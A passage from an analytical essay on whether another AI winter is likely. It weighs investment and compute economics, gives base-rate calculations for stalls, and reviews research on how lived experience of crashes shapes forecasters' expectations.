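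Upkeep has moved from the customer to the supplier. Companies such as DEC had to maintain the rules in their own expert systems, whereas customers of a language model write no rules and get a better model when its developer trains one. But the developer has to keep training new models, and data center owners have to keep replacing chips. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a typical 200-megawatt campus for training AI costs $8.2 billion, about two-thirds of it for computing equipment that will be out of date long before the building is.

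The cost of using AI has either fallen steeply or stayed level, depending on what is measured. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games, and found that it fell about 13-fold a year. At the start of 2025, scoring 75 percent on a set of doctoral-level science questions cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. But Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, estimates that the price of AI services, adjusted for quality, only roughly halves each year, and finds that the price per completed task has stopped falling. Newer models work through problems at length before they answer, and the extra text has cancelled out the lower price of each word.

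These results can all be true. Last year's abilities sell for very little, and customers who always buy the newest model get better results for about the same money as before. The falling price of existing abilities is encouraging for a capability forecast, because abilities that are expensive today are likely to become cheap. It is also a risk for lenders, because the price of any particular ability may collapse before the loan is repaid.

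### Hardware that a rival could undercut

Lisp machines lost to general-purpose workstations that cost far less. Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, also has rivals. Google designs its own chips, called TPUs. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of the TPUs shipped by Google's partner Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

If Nvidia lost its lead, its shareholders would suffer, as would lenders who had taken its older chips as collateral, but AI developers would get cheaper computing. Unlike Lisp machines, AI chips have a huge market, so the most likely replacement for an Nvidia chip is another AI chip. This cause of past failures is present again, but it threatens hardware suppliers more than the AI field.

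### Methods that fail to scale

Expert systems became harder to maintain as their rules multiplied, whereas neural networks have so far kept improving as developers gave them more computing power. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. AI has also begun to do some of the work of AI research. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers would pay, has recently doubled about every month. This figure tracks usage and doesn't show how much faster the research goes. But in the 1980s a knowledge engineer had to add every new rule, and nothing comparable to these agents relieved the shortage of engineers.

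Money and chips are now the more likely limits. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If the largest training runs keep growing fivefold a year while the supply of new chips grows 2.5-fold, their share of that supply must double every year, which cannot continue for long. Growth in training compute, the total calculation used to train a model, will therefore probably slow even if nothing goes wrong in the markets.

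### Is it a bubble?

A bubble is a rise in prices that the future income from the assets cannot justify. In *The AI Bubble*, Baker (2026) argues that investors are sending money to the wrong places and that an early crash would do less damage than a late one. The best evidence for this view is the scale of the spending and how far it runs ahead of the income. Van Nieuwerburgh projects $10.3 trillion of American investment in data centers and power from 2025 to 2032, an average of 3.6 percent of output a year. Slides from Columbia Business School give 2.4 percent for the railroads from 1865 to 1890 and 0.8 percent for telecommunications from 1996 to 2003. In *The AI spending boom terrifies me*, Ahamed (2026), a historian of finance whose latest book is about the boom that ended in the crash of 1873, is worried by the comparison with railroads.

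Investors have also priced in a great deal of growth. By Parekh's figures, they value Anthropic at about 15 times its annualized revenue and OpenAI at about 18 times. Furman calculates that seven companies account for two-fifths of the rise in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT appeared. Faridi (2026) reported in *Sharp AI Stocks Sell-Off Leads To S&P 500 Correction* that by December 1, 2026, a fall in AI shares had wiped out the year's gains in the S&P 500 index of large American companies and taken it into a "correction", usually defined as a drop of at least 10 percent from a recent peak.

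Anthropic's accounts show that it can meet its commitments only if its revenue keeps growing. About $70.7 billion of its computing commitments falls due in the year to September 2027. That is nearly $18 billion a quarter, slightly more than its total revenue in the third quarter of 2026, so without further growth these contracts alone would take all its revenue.

But the same accounts also contain the best reply, which is that sales kept growing. Anthropic's existing commitments average about $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030. To cover them, its revenue would have to rise about 45 percent above the October 2026 level. Revenue had risen ninefold in the ten months before October 2026. Customers also seem to want more AI than the data centers can supply. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, finds that demand for tokens, the fragments of words that language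 models read and write, appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. More than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in the past year, so it does not depend on a few buyers who are experimenting with AI.

The reply doesn't account for Anthropic's other costs, or for the computing it will need beyond what it has already ordered if its sales keep growing. Despite the shortage at today's prices, customers might not pay enough to cover the full cost of the chips. The revenue rules out the idea that hardly anyone wants the product, but investors may still have overpaid for their shares, even if the technology is as useful as they hoped.

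### A crash without a stall

A financial crash is a sudden fall in share prices and investment, and a capability stall is a long period in which AI systems improve little. Either can happen without the other. Models might stop improving while companies keep selling the existing ones at a profit, or a rise in interest rates might stop the building of data centers while models are still improving quickly. It is natural to expect the two together because disappointing products helped cause the fall in investment in the 1980s.

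Rapid progress could cause a crash. If new chips and better algorithms make a given ability 13 times cheaper every year, the owner of a three-year-old data center has to compete with much cheaper suppliers. Van Nieuwerburgh lists obsolescence among the main risks to lenders. A forecaster who expected funding trouble for this reason would be predicting faster progress than many optimists do.

Furman used the Federal Reserve's main model of the American economy to estimate what would happen to growth if the building boom and the gains in AI shares both reversed. In the simulation, growth was about half a percentage point lower in the following year and a quarter of a point lower in the year after, well short of a recession. The effect is small partly because companies import most of the equipment, so the boom has added only about 0.3 percent to output, or 0.6 percent with the rise in share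 prices. But the simulation does not account for a chain of defaults among lenders whose exposure nobody can see clearly. That kind of crash would be more dangerous and more likely to cut off AI companies' funding for years.

### If investment halved

A crash might slow the growth of training compute. If investment in 2027 fell to half its 2026 level and stayed there for three years, that would count as a winter even under the stricter funding definition.

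The calculation needs an estimate of how much more computing power a dollar buys each year. Vanguard's figures for the five companies imply that their spending grew about 1.8-fold a year from 2024 to 2026, while sales of computing power grew about 2.5-fold. Dividing the growth in sales by the growth in spending gives an estimate that a dollar bought about 1.4 times as much computing power each year as the year before. This is approximate because other companies also buy AI chips and the five spend money on much else.

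Suppose the computing power bought in 2026 is one unit. At recent growth rates, purchases were about 0.4 units in 2025 and 0.16 in 2024, so all the AI chips in the world at the end of 2026 total about 1.6 units. Because chips keep improving, half of 2026's spending would buy 0.5 × 1.4 = 0.7 units in 2027 and 1.4 units in 2029. The table compares this with what companies would buy if they spent as much as analysts expect. According to Vanguard, that is about $1.1 trillion in 2027, $1.2 trillion in 2028 and $1.1 trillion in 2029.

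| Year | Bought, if investment halves | Total at year's end | Bought, on analysts' forecasts | Total at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 2027 | 0.7 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| 2028 | 1.0 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 6.6 |
| 2029 | 1.4 | 4.7 | 3.9 | 10.5 |

After three years of halved investment, the world would still have almost three times as much AI computing power as at the start. Under the analysts' forecasts, it would have about six and a half times as much, and would have reached the crash scenario's final total in the spring of 2028, about twenty months sooner than in the crash.

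If the largest training run always used the same share of the world's chips, its compute would grow in step with these totals. In either case, growth would be much slower than the recent trend of fivefold a year, which would multiply training compute by 125 in three years. Most of the slowdown in this example comes from spending leveling off at a little over $1 trillion a year, as analysts already expect, and the rest comes from the crash.

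The installed chips make the result hard to overturn. If investment fell by 90 percent instead of half, and companies also scrapped every chip they had bought before 2026, the world would have about 1.6 units at the end of 2029, the same as at the end of 2026. Hardware growth would stall, but the world would not return to the computers of an earlier decade.

Better algorithms would add to this. *The Price of Progress*, a 2025 study of what it costs to run language models, estimates that algorithms bring a gain of about threefold a year, not counting cheaper chips and competition. If training improved at the same rate, three years would bring a 27-fold gain, much larger than the difference between the two columns of totals. A crash would slow this work as well, because companies would lay off researchers and run fewer experiments. But even if the gain fell to twofold a year, or eightfold over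 three years, developers could train models as though they had about 23 times as much computing power as in 2026.

All this assumes that someone keeps training large models. After a bankruptcy, the chips' new owner might prefer to rent them to customers rather than risk them on a long, expensive training run. Large runs also need thousands of chips in one place under one company's control, so the world's total number of chips is only a rough guide to what any one developer could do. But if customer demand fell, chips would sit idle, and training would be an obvious use for them. Halving investment would probably slow the growth of capabilities considerably, but a complete stall would need another cause, such as a failure of the methods.

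### What the railway and internet busts left behind

Earlier crashes offer some support for this. Kshirsagar's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* finds that when the railroad, electricity and telecommunications bubbles burst, investors lost money but society kept infrastructure that went on raising productivity. Railroad investment averaged 2.4 percent of output from 1865 to 1890, a period that includes the crash of 1873. Investment must therefore have been very large in other years, and the crash did not end railroad building.

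The internet is the more recent example. In 1998 the economist Paul Krugman predicted that its growth would soon slow drastically, and that by 2005 its effect on the economy would prove no greater than the fax machine's. Smith (2026), in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, contrasts this forecast with later studies that found large benefits to households from internet access and online shopping. Internet shares crashed in 2000. An observer who took the crash as evidence that Krugman was right would have mistaken a fall in funding for a failure of adoption.

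Kshirsagar doubts that AI will follow the pattern. One reason for doubt is that railway track and optical fiber last for decades, while most of the money in an AI data center goes into chips that soon become obsolete. This matters little over three years, as the calculation shows, but if the world stopped buying chips for ten years, it would be left with buildings, power lines and outdated computers.

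These cases are also hard to use for predicting capabilities, because they show that people keep using a technology after its investors lose money, not that the technology keeps improving. To keep improving, AI needs researchers and large experiments as well as the infrastructure it already has. Progress in speech and handwriting recognition during the last AI winter is more direct evidence that research can survive a crash. But that research was cheap enough for a few sponsors to sustain, so it offers less guidance about how a leading laboratory would manage if it had to operate on a tenth of its present budget.

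### A deliberate slowdown

AI progress might also slow because developers or governments choose to slow it. A company could postpone training a new model until it had better security, or a law could require a delay between model generations. Investors and customers might be just as eager as before, so this would not be a winter in McDermott's sense, though it could count as one under the RAND definition.

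A winter and a deliberate slowdown would look different as they happened. In a winter, chips would be cheap, data centers would stand half empty and researchers would leave for other fields. In a deliberate slowdown, chips would still be in demand, and progress could resume quickly once the restriction ended. Some cases would be harder to classify. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) linked a fall in AI shares in early November to midterm voters' support for limits on data centers. If such limits became widespread, investment might fall because companies had nowhere to build, and the statistics would look much like those of a winter.

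In scoring forecasts, the reason for a slowdown matters as much as the date. Suppose a veteran says in 2026 that machines will not match human researchers by 2030 because the money will run out. If governments then hold back development and the milestone is missed, the veteran scores well despite being wrong about the cause. Some forecasters avoid this problem by making their timelines conditional on work going as fast as is technically feasible. A deliberate slowdown would leave such a forecast untested, so it would not show whether remembering the 1980s had helped or hurt.

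## How much a forecaster should infer from so few downturns

AI has had one or two winters in the 70 years since 1956, depending on whether the disputed downturn of the 1970s counts. That is very little data, but a forecaster can still use it to estimate roughly how likely another winter is and how much that risk should lower a forecast of what AI will be able to do.

### The chance of another winter

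The simplest assumption is that winters start at random, at the same average rate in every decade. If the true rate were two in 70 years, the chance of at least one starting in the next five years would be about 13 percent. But two events are weak evidence of the true rate. Two winters in 70 years could also have happened by chance if the true average were one every 20 years or one every century.

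A Gamma-Poisson model allows for this by averaging over all possible rates. The rate, λ, is the average number of winters that start in a year. Before looking at the record, the forecaster gives each value of λ a starting weight, known as a prior. The Jeffreys prior makes the weight proportional to 1/√λ. According to *Rethinking Laplace's Rule of Succession*, this prior is attractive because the result should not depend on how the rate is expressed. A forecaster will get the same answer whether they work in winters per year or years between winters.

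The forecaster then multiplies each weight by the probability of seeing exactly *n* winters in 70 years at that rate, which is proportional to λⁿe^(−70λ). Rates that fit the record badly lose most of their weight, and the new weights follow a curve called a gamma distribution. Each rate also implies a probability, e^(−5λ), that no winter will start in the next five years. The average of these probabilities, using the new weights, is (70/75)^(*n* + 0.5). The chance of at least one winter is therefore

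1 − (70/75)^(*n* + 0.5)

The fraction, 70/75, is the chance that an event equally likely to happen at any time in a 75-year period happens in the first 70 years. The exponent is the number of such events, plus a half from the prior.

| Winters since 1956 | Chance of another within 5 years | Chance within 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 18% |
| 2 | 16% | 28% |
| 3 | 21% | 37% |

Leaving out the 1970s winter lowers the estimated chance of a winter within five years by more than a third, but both estimates are very uncertain. With two winters, the model gives a 90 percent probability that the true rate is between one winter every 13 years and one every 120 years, which implies a five-year chance of 4 to 33 percent. With one winter, the corresponding range is 1 to 24 percent, so the two ranges largely overlap.

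The last row of the table is there because some historians might count a third winter. *Semantic Web and Software Agents* (2025) compares published charts of AI's ups and downs by putting them on one scale from −10 to +10. None of the charts shows a boom for the Semantic Web, an attempt to label web pages so that programs could reason about their contents, and most show the years of that work as part of a winter. Someone who worked on the Semantic Web might well remember a boom and a bust that the charts leave out.

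The choice of prior matters too. Epoch AI's *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* recommends the same formula with *n* + 1 as the power, which gives 19 percent for two winters and 13 percent for one. When Open Philanthropy estimated the chance of human-level AI by 2036 from the failure to build it by 2020, it found severe problems with Laplace's rule and instead based its starting assumptions on comparable cases and common sense. With so few winters, forecasters need that kind of judgment whichever formula they use.

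### Which past cases to count

A base rate is how often an event has happened in comparable past cases, and the set of cases chosen as comparable is the reference class. *Base Rates and Reference Classes* (2021), notes for a university forecasting course, shows how easily the choice of reference class changes the base rate. Its example, from November 2021, is whether Joe Biden would still be president three years later. American presidents had completed 49 of 58 terms, or 84 percent. But Biden had already served 288 days, and excluding presidents who left office that early in a term raised the figure to 92 percent.

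The formula for AI winters has a similar weakness, because it treats 1995 and 2026 as equally likely years for a winter to start. A winter is a fall after a boom, so only boom years should count. On the usual dates, AI was booming from 1956 to 1973, from 1980 to 1987 and since 2012, which makes 38 years with two winters. Using 38 years instead of 70 raises the five-year chance to 27 percent. If the 1970s had no winter, the first boom lasted until 1987, which makes 45 boom years with one winter and a five-year chance of 15 percent.

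Investment booms in general are a larger reference class. Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2017), in *Bubbles for Fama*, looked for every American industry since 1928 whose shares had at least doubled in two years and beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. In 21 of the 40 cases they found, or 53 percent, the shares fell by at least 40 percent at some point in the next two years. The chance was 20 percent after a rise of 50 points above the market and 80 percent after a rise of 150. For comparison, *Is It Possible to Identify Bubbles?* (Advisor Perspectives, 2017) puts the chance of such a crash in a random two-year period at 14 percent.

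These figures support a veteran's worry about AI shares. Growing sales would not be much reason to relax, because in the American data sales growth did not help identify which booms would crash. But Greenwood and colleagues also point out that histories of bubbles usually start from the ones that burst. American health-care shares more than doubled between 1976 and 1978, then rose by over 65 percent a year for three more years. Few people tell stories about that boom, so a forecaster who relies on remembered cases will overestimate how often booms crash. The 40 cases are also weaker evidence than they seem, because four were parts of the internet boom of the late 1990s.

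Bubbles also form around technologies that succeed. *Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles* examined 51 major innovations introduced between 1825 and 2000 and found bubbles in the shares of the companies behind them in 73 percent of cases. More radical innovations had larger bubbles. The shares still beat expectations when measured from the start of the bubble to its end. A bubble is therefore a poor reason to think a technology is worthless, though the sample includes only major innovations and so can't show how often bubbles form around technologies that never work.

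### Measured technology trends

For a capability forecast, the more relevant question is how often improving technologies stop improving. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) studied this using the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, DNA sequencing and Japanese beer. For various past years, they calculated the average yearly change in a technology's cost over the previous five years and forecast that it would continue. They then compared 6,391 of these forecasts, made up to 20 years ahead, with the actual costs.

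Their model treats progress as a steady trend with random shocks. If *y* is the logarithm of the cost and μ its average yearly change, then

*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + μ + shock

A forecast can go wrong because shocks build up over time, or because a few years of data gave a misleading estimate of μ. In the simplest version of the model, the expected squared error of a forecast made τ years ahead from *m* years of data is proportional to

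τ + τ²/*m*

With five years of data, this is 1.2 for a forecast one year ahead, 10 for five years and 100 for twenty. Typical errors grow with its square root, so they are about three times as large at five years as at one, and nine times as large at twenty. The real errors were larger than this version of the model predicts, because good and bad years tended to come in runs. Once Farmer and Lafond allowed for that, the model predicted the size of the errors well.

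Trends sometimes broke, but not often or badly enough to make the forecasts useless. Forecasts of up to 11 years showed no significant tendency to overestimate or underestimate progress. Beyond that, progress was slightly slower than the trend implied. The faster a technology improved, the more erratic its progress was. Among the fastest, the typical yearly shock was about three-quarters the size of the yearly trend.

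Put into Farmer and Lafond's error formula, that ratio implies that a fast-improving technology with five to ten years of past data has roughly a 5 to 10 percent chance of stalling completely, meaning it would be no cheaper five years later. For solar panels, which have improved more slowly but over a longer period, Farmer and Lafond themselves calculated a 5 percent chance that the price in 2030 would be at or above its 2013 level.

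| Reference class | Event | Period | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years of AI since 1956 | A new winter | 5 years | 10–16% |
| AI's boom years | A new winter | 5 years | 15–27% |
| Industries whose shares soared | Shares fall at least 40% | 2 years | 53% |
| Fast-improving technologies | No fall in cost | 5 years | 5–10% |

The risk to investors is much higher than the risk to progress. A forecaster who remembers "the AI winter" as a single event could easily assume the two risks are the same, and so overestimate the risk to progress.

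But the estimate for technologies is probably too low for AI. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no significant improvement over the whole record, but a forecaster at the start could not have known which ones to drop. They measured costs, and new abilities may be harder to predict than the falling cost of existing ones. AI is also changing much faster than anything in their data. The cost of DNA sequencing, their fastest case, fell by slightly more than half each year, while the lowest cost of achieving a given AI test score has been falling about 13-fold a year.

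Some technologies stop improving. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of passenger aircraft, whose speed rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. The report includes a scenario from the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, in which AI progress stalls in the same way before 2030. Possible causes include poorer returns from larger training runs, a shortage of computing power and a large drop in investment. The OECD judged the scenario plausible but did not say how plausible, so it helps explain how a stall could happen but doesn't add another estimate to the base rates above.

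### Weighting old cases by their likeness to the present

AI in 1987 was so different from AI in 2026 that it seems wrong to give the 1987 winter full weight. A forecaster can discount the old record for this reason, but has to discount the years when no winter started, such as those in the 1960s, along with the winters.

If the years before 2012 get half weight, their two winters in 56 years count as one winter in 28 years. Adding the 14 years since 2012 makes one winter in 42 years. The formula then gives 1 − (42/47)^1.5, or about 16 percent, the same as before. If the years before 2012 get no weight, the record is 14 years without a winter, and the formula still gives 14 percent. For a forecaster who counts only one past winter, ignoring the years before 2012 raises the estimate from 10 percent to 14 percent.

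This happens because 14 quiet years are too few to show that winters are rare. With so little data, the prior largely determines the answer, and Epoch AI's version of the formula would give 26 percent. An optimist who says "this time is different" may be right, but needs evidence about the present boom, not just reasons to dismiss the earlier ones.

It is also hard to judge how closely the present resembles a past downturn. Experiments on analogy have found that people more easily recall cases that look similar than cases that work the same way, even though they consider analogies based on how things work sounder. Excited news coverage and expensive start-ups will remind someone who worked in AI in 1985 of that period, whether or not today's systems share the faults of expert systems.

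Comparing causes is one way to avoid this. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) describes three limits on an AI method: the patterns it can represent, the computation it requires and the amount of data it needs for reliable results. It calls a method fragile when at least two of these limits apply at once with realistic budgets. The simple neural networks of the 1960s could not represent some patterns that today's much deeper networks can, but a shortage of computing power or data could still hold today's methods back. The definition is a useful checklist, but it is based on methods that had already failed, and the paper says it is not a historical law.

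The Economist's *What if the AI bubble bursts* uses a method it calls "rough-and-ready" to compare AI with ten past bubbles on other features, such as what set them off, how much companies spent, how long the assets lasted and who the investors were. These features are relevant to how much damage a crash would do to the economy, but only the lifespan of the assets matters much to whether AI would keep improving. A case can therefore deserve much more weight in a funding forecast than in a capability forecast.

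### Experiments on forecasting from analogies

Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, tested whether people forecast better when they use past cases systematically. They asked experts to predict the decisions that people would make in eight conflicts. Some experts gave only their judgment. Others listed similar past cases, rated how similar each was, and matched each one's outcome to one of the possible outcomes of the new conflict. An administrator then turned these answers into a forecast.

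Unaided experts were right 32 percent of the time, little better than chance. Forecasts from structured analogies were right 46 percent of the time. Among experts who thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one, accuracy rose to 60 percent.

This last result is the best experimental evidence in favor of veterans, since they have direct experience. But it comes from people who also thought of a second case, and the two advantages may not work separately. A veteran who can only think of the 1980s would not have qualified for that group. The experts who did qualify may also have known more about conflicts in general, because nobody assigned experience at random. And a conflict has few possible outcomes, with the actual one usually clear quite soon, so forecasting it is very different from forecasting the future of AI.

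Feeling sure of an analogy is not a sign that it is right. INFORMS's *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* describes a related study in which experts' 68 high-confidence forecasts were right 28 percent of the time, while their 35 low-confidence forecasts were right 41 percent of the time. With so few forecasts, the gap could be due to chance, but the results don't support giving a vivid memory extra trust.

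Later evidence on the method is mostly favorable. The review *Forecasting* (2020) cites a 2015 study that found structured analogies and group discussion could make forecasts 50 percent more accurate than unaided judgment, but Green and Armstrong had found that collaboration did not help.

The method is only as good as its list of cases. When Green and Armstrong applied it to global warming, they described the situation to be forecast as an "alarm" over dangerous man-made warming. In *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles*, Gelman (2013) liked the general approach but found the execution "disturbingly flawed". Someone who looks for precedents for an alarm will tend to find false alarms. Similarly, someone who looks for past events that resemble an AI winter leaves out the booms that kept going.

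### The limit on a justified discount

Suppose a forecaster thinks an AI milestone has a 50 percent chance of arriving within five years if progress continues, and then remembers that progress might stall. Let *p* be the chance of the milestone without a stall, *w* the chance of a stall, and *r* the chance that the milestone arrives despite one. The combined probability is

(1 − *w*)*p* + *wr*

Since *r* cannot be less than zero, the forecast is at least (1 − *w*)*p*. If *p* is 50 percent, that minimum is 42 percent when *w* is 16 percent and 45 percent when *w* is 10 percent. Even with the 27 percent estimate of *w* from AI's boom years, the minimum is about 37 percent.

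The chance of a winter can therefore justify some caution about a forecast, but not dismissing it. The risk of a stall alone would lower a forecast from 40 percent to 10 percent only if the chance of a stall were at least 75 percent, and none of the estimates for AI winters comes close to that.

In practice the justified discount is smaller still. The 16 percent is the chance that a winter starts within the five years, and one that started in the fifth year would come too late to stop most milestones. A funding winter might also slow progress without stopping it, as happened with speech recognition in the 1990s. If only half of all winters stopped the milestone, a forecast of 50 percent would fall to 46. A forecaster should also include in *w* other things that might stall progress, such as a deliberate slowdown, but can't estimate how likely they are from the number of past winters.

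For longer timelines, the expected delay is the useful quantity. With two past winters, the model gives an average of about 0.7 winters starting in the next 20 years. If each stopped all progress for seven years, the average delay would be about five years. With a single past winter that lasted two decades, as Haigh describes it, the model gives an average of about 0.4 winters, and the average delay would be nearly nine years if each also stopped all progress. A veteran who adds ten years to a date 20 years away is therefore assuming a longer delay than even the worst reading of the record supports.

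### When early success misleads

A veteran could reply that this calculation takes *p* for granted. On this view, the lesson of the 1980s is that impressive early results are a bad guide to what comes next, rather than that money sometimes runs out. If so, remembering the 1980s should lower *p* itself, and the limit on the discount no longer applies.

Early success can mislead because researchers solve the easy cases first. Keeping a self-driving car between cones in an open desert is much easier than driving it through a busy city. Small errors also add up in long tasks. A system that gets each step right 90 percent of the time would look almost finished in a demonstration of any one step, but if a job has 20 steps and the errors are independent, it completes the whole job correctly only 12 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, it succeeds 82 percent of the time, but getting there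 means removing nine errors out of ten.

Remembering past failures can change a forecast substantially. Suppose a forecaster gave a milestone a 20 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 4, before seeing recent results. If the forecaster judges those results four times as likely if the milestone is near as if it is far away, the odds become even, or 50 percent. But if the forecaster remembers that expert systems also produced impressive results before they failed, and judges the results only twice as likely, the odds become 1 to 2, or 33 percent. Allowing for a 16 percent chance of a stall lowers that to 28 percent. Most of the fall from 50 percent comes from treating the results as weaker evidence, so the strongest reason to listen to veterans is their knowledge of technical failure, not of how often winters occur.

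Farmer and Lafond's forecasts test this idea, since each relied on only five years of early progress. If early success usually misled, their forecasts should have been consistently too optimistic, and up to 11 years ahead they were not. But the 13 technologies they left out include American nuclear power, one of the best examples of a technology that disappointed. For decades, forecasts of its cost were too low by a factor of about three, while the actual cost rose. Some of the others, such as corn and crude oil, were never promising new technologies, so not all 13 are failures. The test shows that a trend is a good guide once a technology is really improving, but it is less help in deciding whether an early success is the start of such a trend.

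For AI itself, the evidence differs by type of task. Sarma and colleagues report that leading tests of AI often become too easy within two years of release, and that test questions have turned up in the data used to train models. A high score may partly reflect answers the model has already seen, a modern version of success on easy cases. The International Mathematical Olympiad avoids this problem by setting new questions every year. Forecasters in 2022 gave AI a low chance of reaching gold-medal standard by 2025, and it did so in July 2025, so lowering *p* any further would have made those forecasts worse.

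Everyday work is closer to what the veterans remember, since even the leading models fell short on Epoch AI's staff tasks. A forecaster has good reason to lower *p* for long, many-step jobs whose results are hard to check. The memory of expert systems justifies a much smaller reduction for mathematics and other problems whose answers a computer or an examiner can check.

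## How living through a crash changes people's expectations

Economists have measured how much crashes and high inflation change people's expectations, mostly by studying investors, home buyers and central bankers. They find that people give events they lived through more weight than those events would get in a long historical record. This extra weight fades over time, so if AI researchers are like investors, the AI winter of the late 1980s should now have only a small effect on most veterans' forecasts.

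### Depression babies

Americans who grew up in the 1930s supposedly avoided shares for the rest of their lives. Malmendier and Nagel tested this idea in *Depression Babies* (2011), using surveys of household finances from 1964 to 2007. They calculated the returns on shares and bonds since each household head was born. People who had lived through better share returns were more willing to take financial risks and more likely to own shares, and they put more of their savings into shares. This held after the economists adjusted for age, income, wealth and the year of the survey.

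The adjustment for age matters here because age and memory are hard to separate among AI researchers. Greater caution among older people doesn't by itself explain how share ownership changed. In the 1960s, older Americans, who remembered the Depression, owned relatively few shares. After the poor returns of the 1970s, young people held back more than before compared with older people, because those bad years made up much of the market history the young had lived through.

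American shares lost about 36 percent in 2008, after inflation. Malmendier and Nagel estimate that this crash should have cut share ownership among 30-year-olds by about 6 percentage points, from roughly 20 percent, and among 60-year-olds by about 3 points. The crash made up 6.7 percent of a 30-year-old's weighted experience in 2009. That share falls to 3.8 percent by the time the person is 40 and to 1.7 percent by 60.

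Later work has found similar effects elsewhere, but not in every group. *About depression babies and red diaper babies* (Cordes and Dierkes, 2017) found that among people who grew up in West Germany, the economic growth they had lived through predicted whether they held shares, but it didn't among people who grew up in communist East Germany.

Surveys about inflation give a more direct test because they ask people for a forecast. Malmendier and Nagel (2016), in *Learning from Inflation Experiences*, used 57 years of American survey answers. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, young people expected the most inflation, and the gap between age groups' forecasts reached almost 3 percentage points. High inflation had dominated young people's lives, while older people also remembered stable prices. Overall, when two people's experience implied forecasts one percentage point apart, their stated forecasts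 differed by about two-thirds of a point.

People with long memories were therefore calmer in that case. Good experiences also raise people's optimism about as much as bad ones lower it. A researcher who has known only the AI boom since 2012 is as likely to have a biased view as one who remembers 1987.

### A weighting formula for memories

Malmendier and Nagel describe this with a formula for the weight of each past year. If a person's experience began in year *s*, the weight of a later year *y* is proportional to

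(*y* − *s*)^λ

Dividing by the sum over all the years the person has experienced makes the weights add up to 100 percent. If λ is 0, every year counts equally, and as λ increases, recent years count more. Their estimates of λ for share ownership range from 1.1 to 1.9, so 1.5 is a reasonable middle value.

For an AI researcher who began work in 1980 and makes a forecast at the end of 2026, the weight on 1990 is proportional to 10^1.5, or about 32, and the weight on 2020 is proportional to 40^1.5, or about 253, which is eight times as much. The bust years from 1987 to 1993 together get about 4 percent of the total weight for 1981 to 2026, compared with 15 percent if all years counted equally. The table shows how the bust's weight would have changed over this researcher's career.

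| Year of the forecast | Weight of 1987–1993 under the formula | Weight if all years counted equally |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 84% | 54% |
| 2005 | 17% | 28% |
| 2015 | 7% | 20% |
| 2026 | 4% | 15% |

By 2026 the boom years since 2012 have 62 percent of the weight, and the last four years alone have 20 percent, five times as much as the bust. Suppose the researcher remembers AI improving by 10 percent in every ordinary year and not at all from 1987 to 1993. Their weighted average is 9.6 percent, compared with 10 percent for a newcomer who has seen only ordinary years. A difference that small would be hard to detect in a survey.

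The formula also predicts that a new downturn would change newcomers' forecasts much more than veterans'. If 2027 turned out badly, that year would make up 30 percent of the experience of someone who started in 2020, but only 5 percent of the veteran's.

The bust's 4 percent weight depends on λ and on when the count of years starts. It is 6.5 percent with a λ of 1, which fits the figures for the 2008 crash, and 2.4 percent with a λ of 1.9. Malmendier and Nagel start the count at birth rather than at the beginning of a career. For a researcher born in 1952, this raises the bust's weight to about 9 percent, because the childhood years get the lowest weights.

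The dates of the winter matter even more. If the slump lasted from 1987 to 2010, roughly as Haigh describes it, it has 34 percent of the weight in 2026, and the remembered average in the example would fall from 10 percent to 6.6 percent. Veterans who remember one sharp bust should therefore forecast much like anyone else, but those who remember two decades of disappointment might be noticeably gloomier.

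The calculation assumes that the veteran has kept up with the field. A researcher who retired in 2005 and has had little contact with AI since may still give the bust about the 17 percent weight it had then. Research on shoppers suggests that regular contact matters. *Exposure, Experience, and Expertise* (Malmendier, 2021), a review of this literature, describes a study that matched American households' purchases with their inflation forecasts. Households whose own groceries had risen most in price expected about half a percentage point more inflation than those whose groceries had risen least, when actual inflation was around 1 percent. The prices they paid most often had the most influence, even when these took up little of the budget. By analogy, a veteran who uses current AI models every day should have more recent experience to set against the memory of the 1980s than one who reads about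 them in the newspaper.

### Why a vivid event might not fade

The formula averages over thousands of people, most of whom experienced a crash as bad news about prices. It works less well for people whose lives were severely disrupted by a crash.

Henry Wallich, a governor of the US Federal Reserve from 1975 to 1986, was born in Berlin in 1914 and lived through the German hyperinflation of 1923. He voted against the Fed chair's proposals 27 times, still a record. Nancy Teeters, another governor, recalled that for people like Wallich "fighting inflation was the only thing". With a λ of 1.5, the year 1923 would have had only about 0.2 percent of the weight in Wallich's experience by 1980. German prices also rose so much in 1923 that an average including them means little. When Malmendier and two colleagues studied the Fed's policymakers, they had to give Wallich's hyperinflation a separate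 term in their model.

Psychologists have two explanations for memories like this. People remember events better when they felt strong emotion at the time, which Malmendier calls "emotional tagging". They also tend to judge how common something is by how easily they can think of an example, which is called availability. A researcher who lost a job or closed a company in 1988 may think of that example at once, whatever weight the formula gives the year.

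Present events can also revive an old memory, so the weight people give to 1987 can rise over time. It could have been low in 2005, when few people were excited about AI, and higher in the boom of 2026. The weighting formula doesn't capture this because it only allows the influence of a past event to decline.

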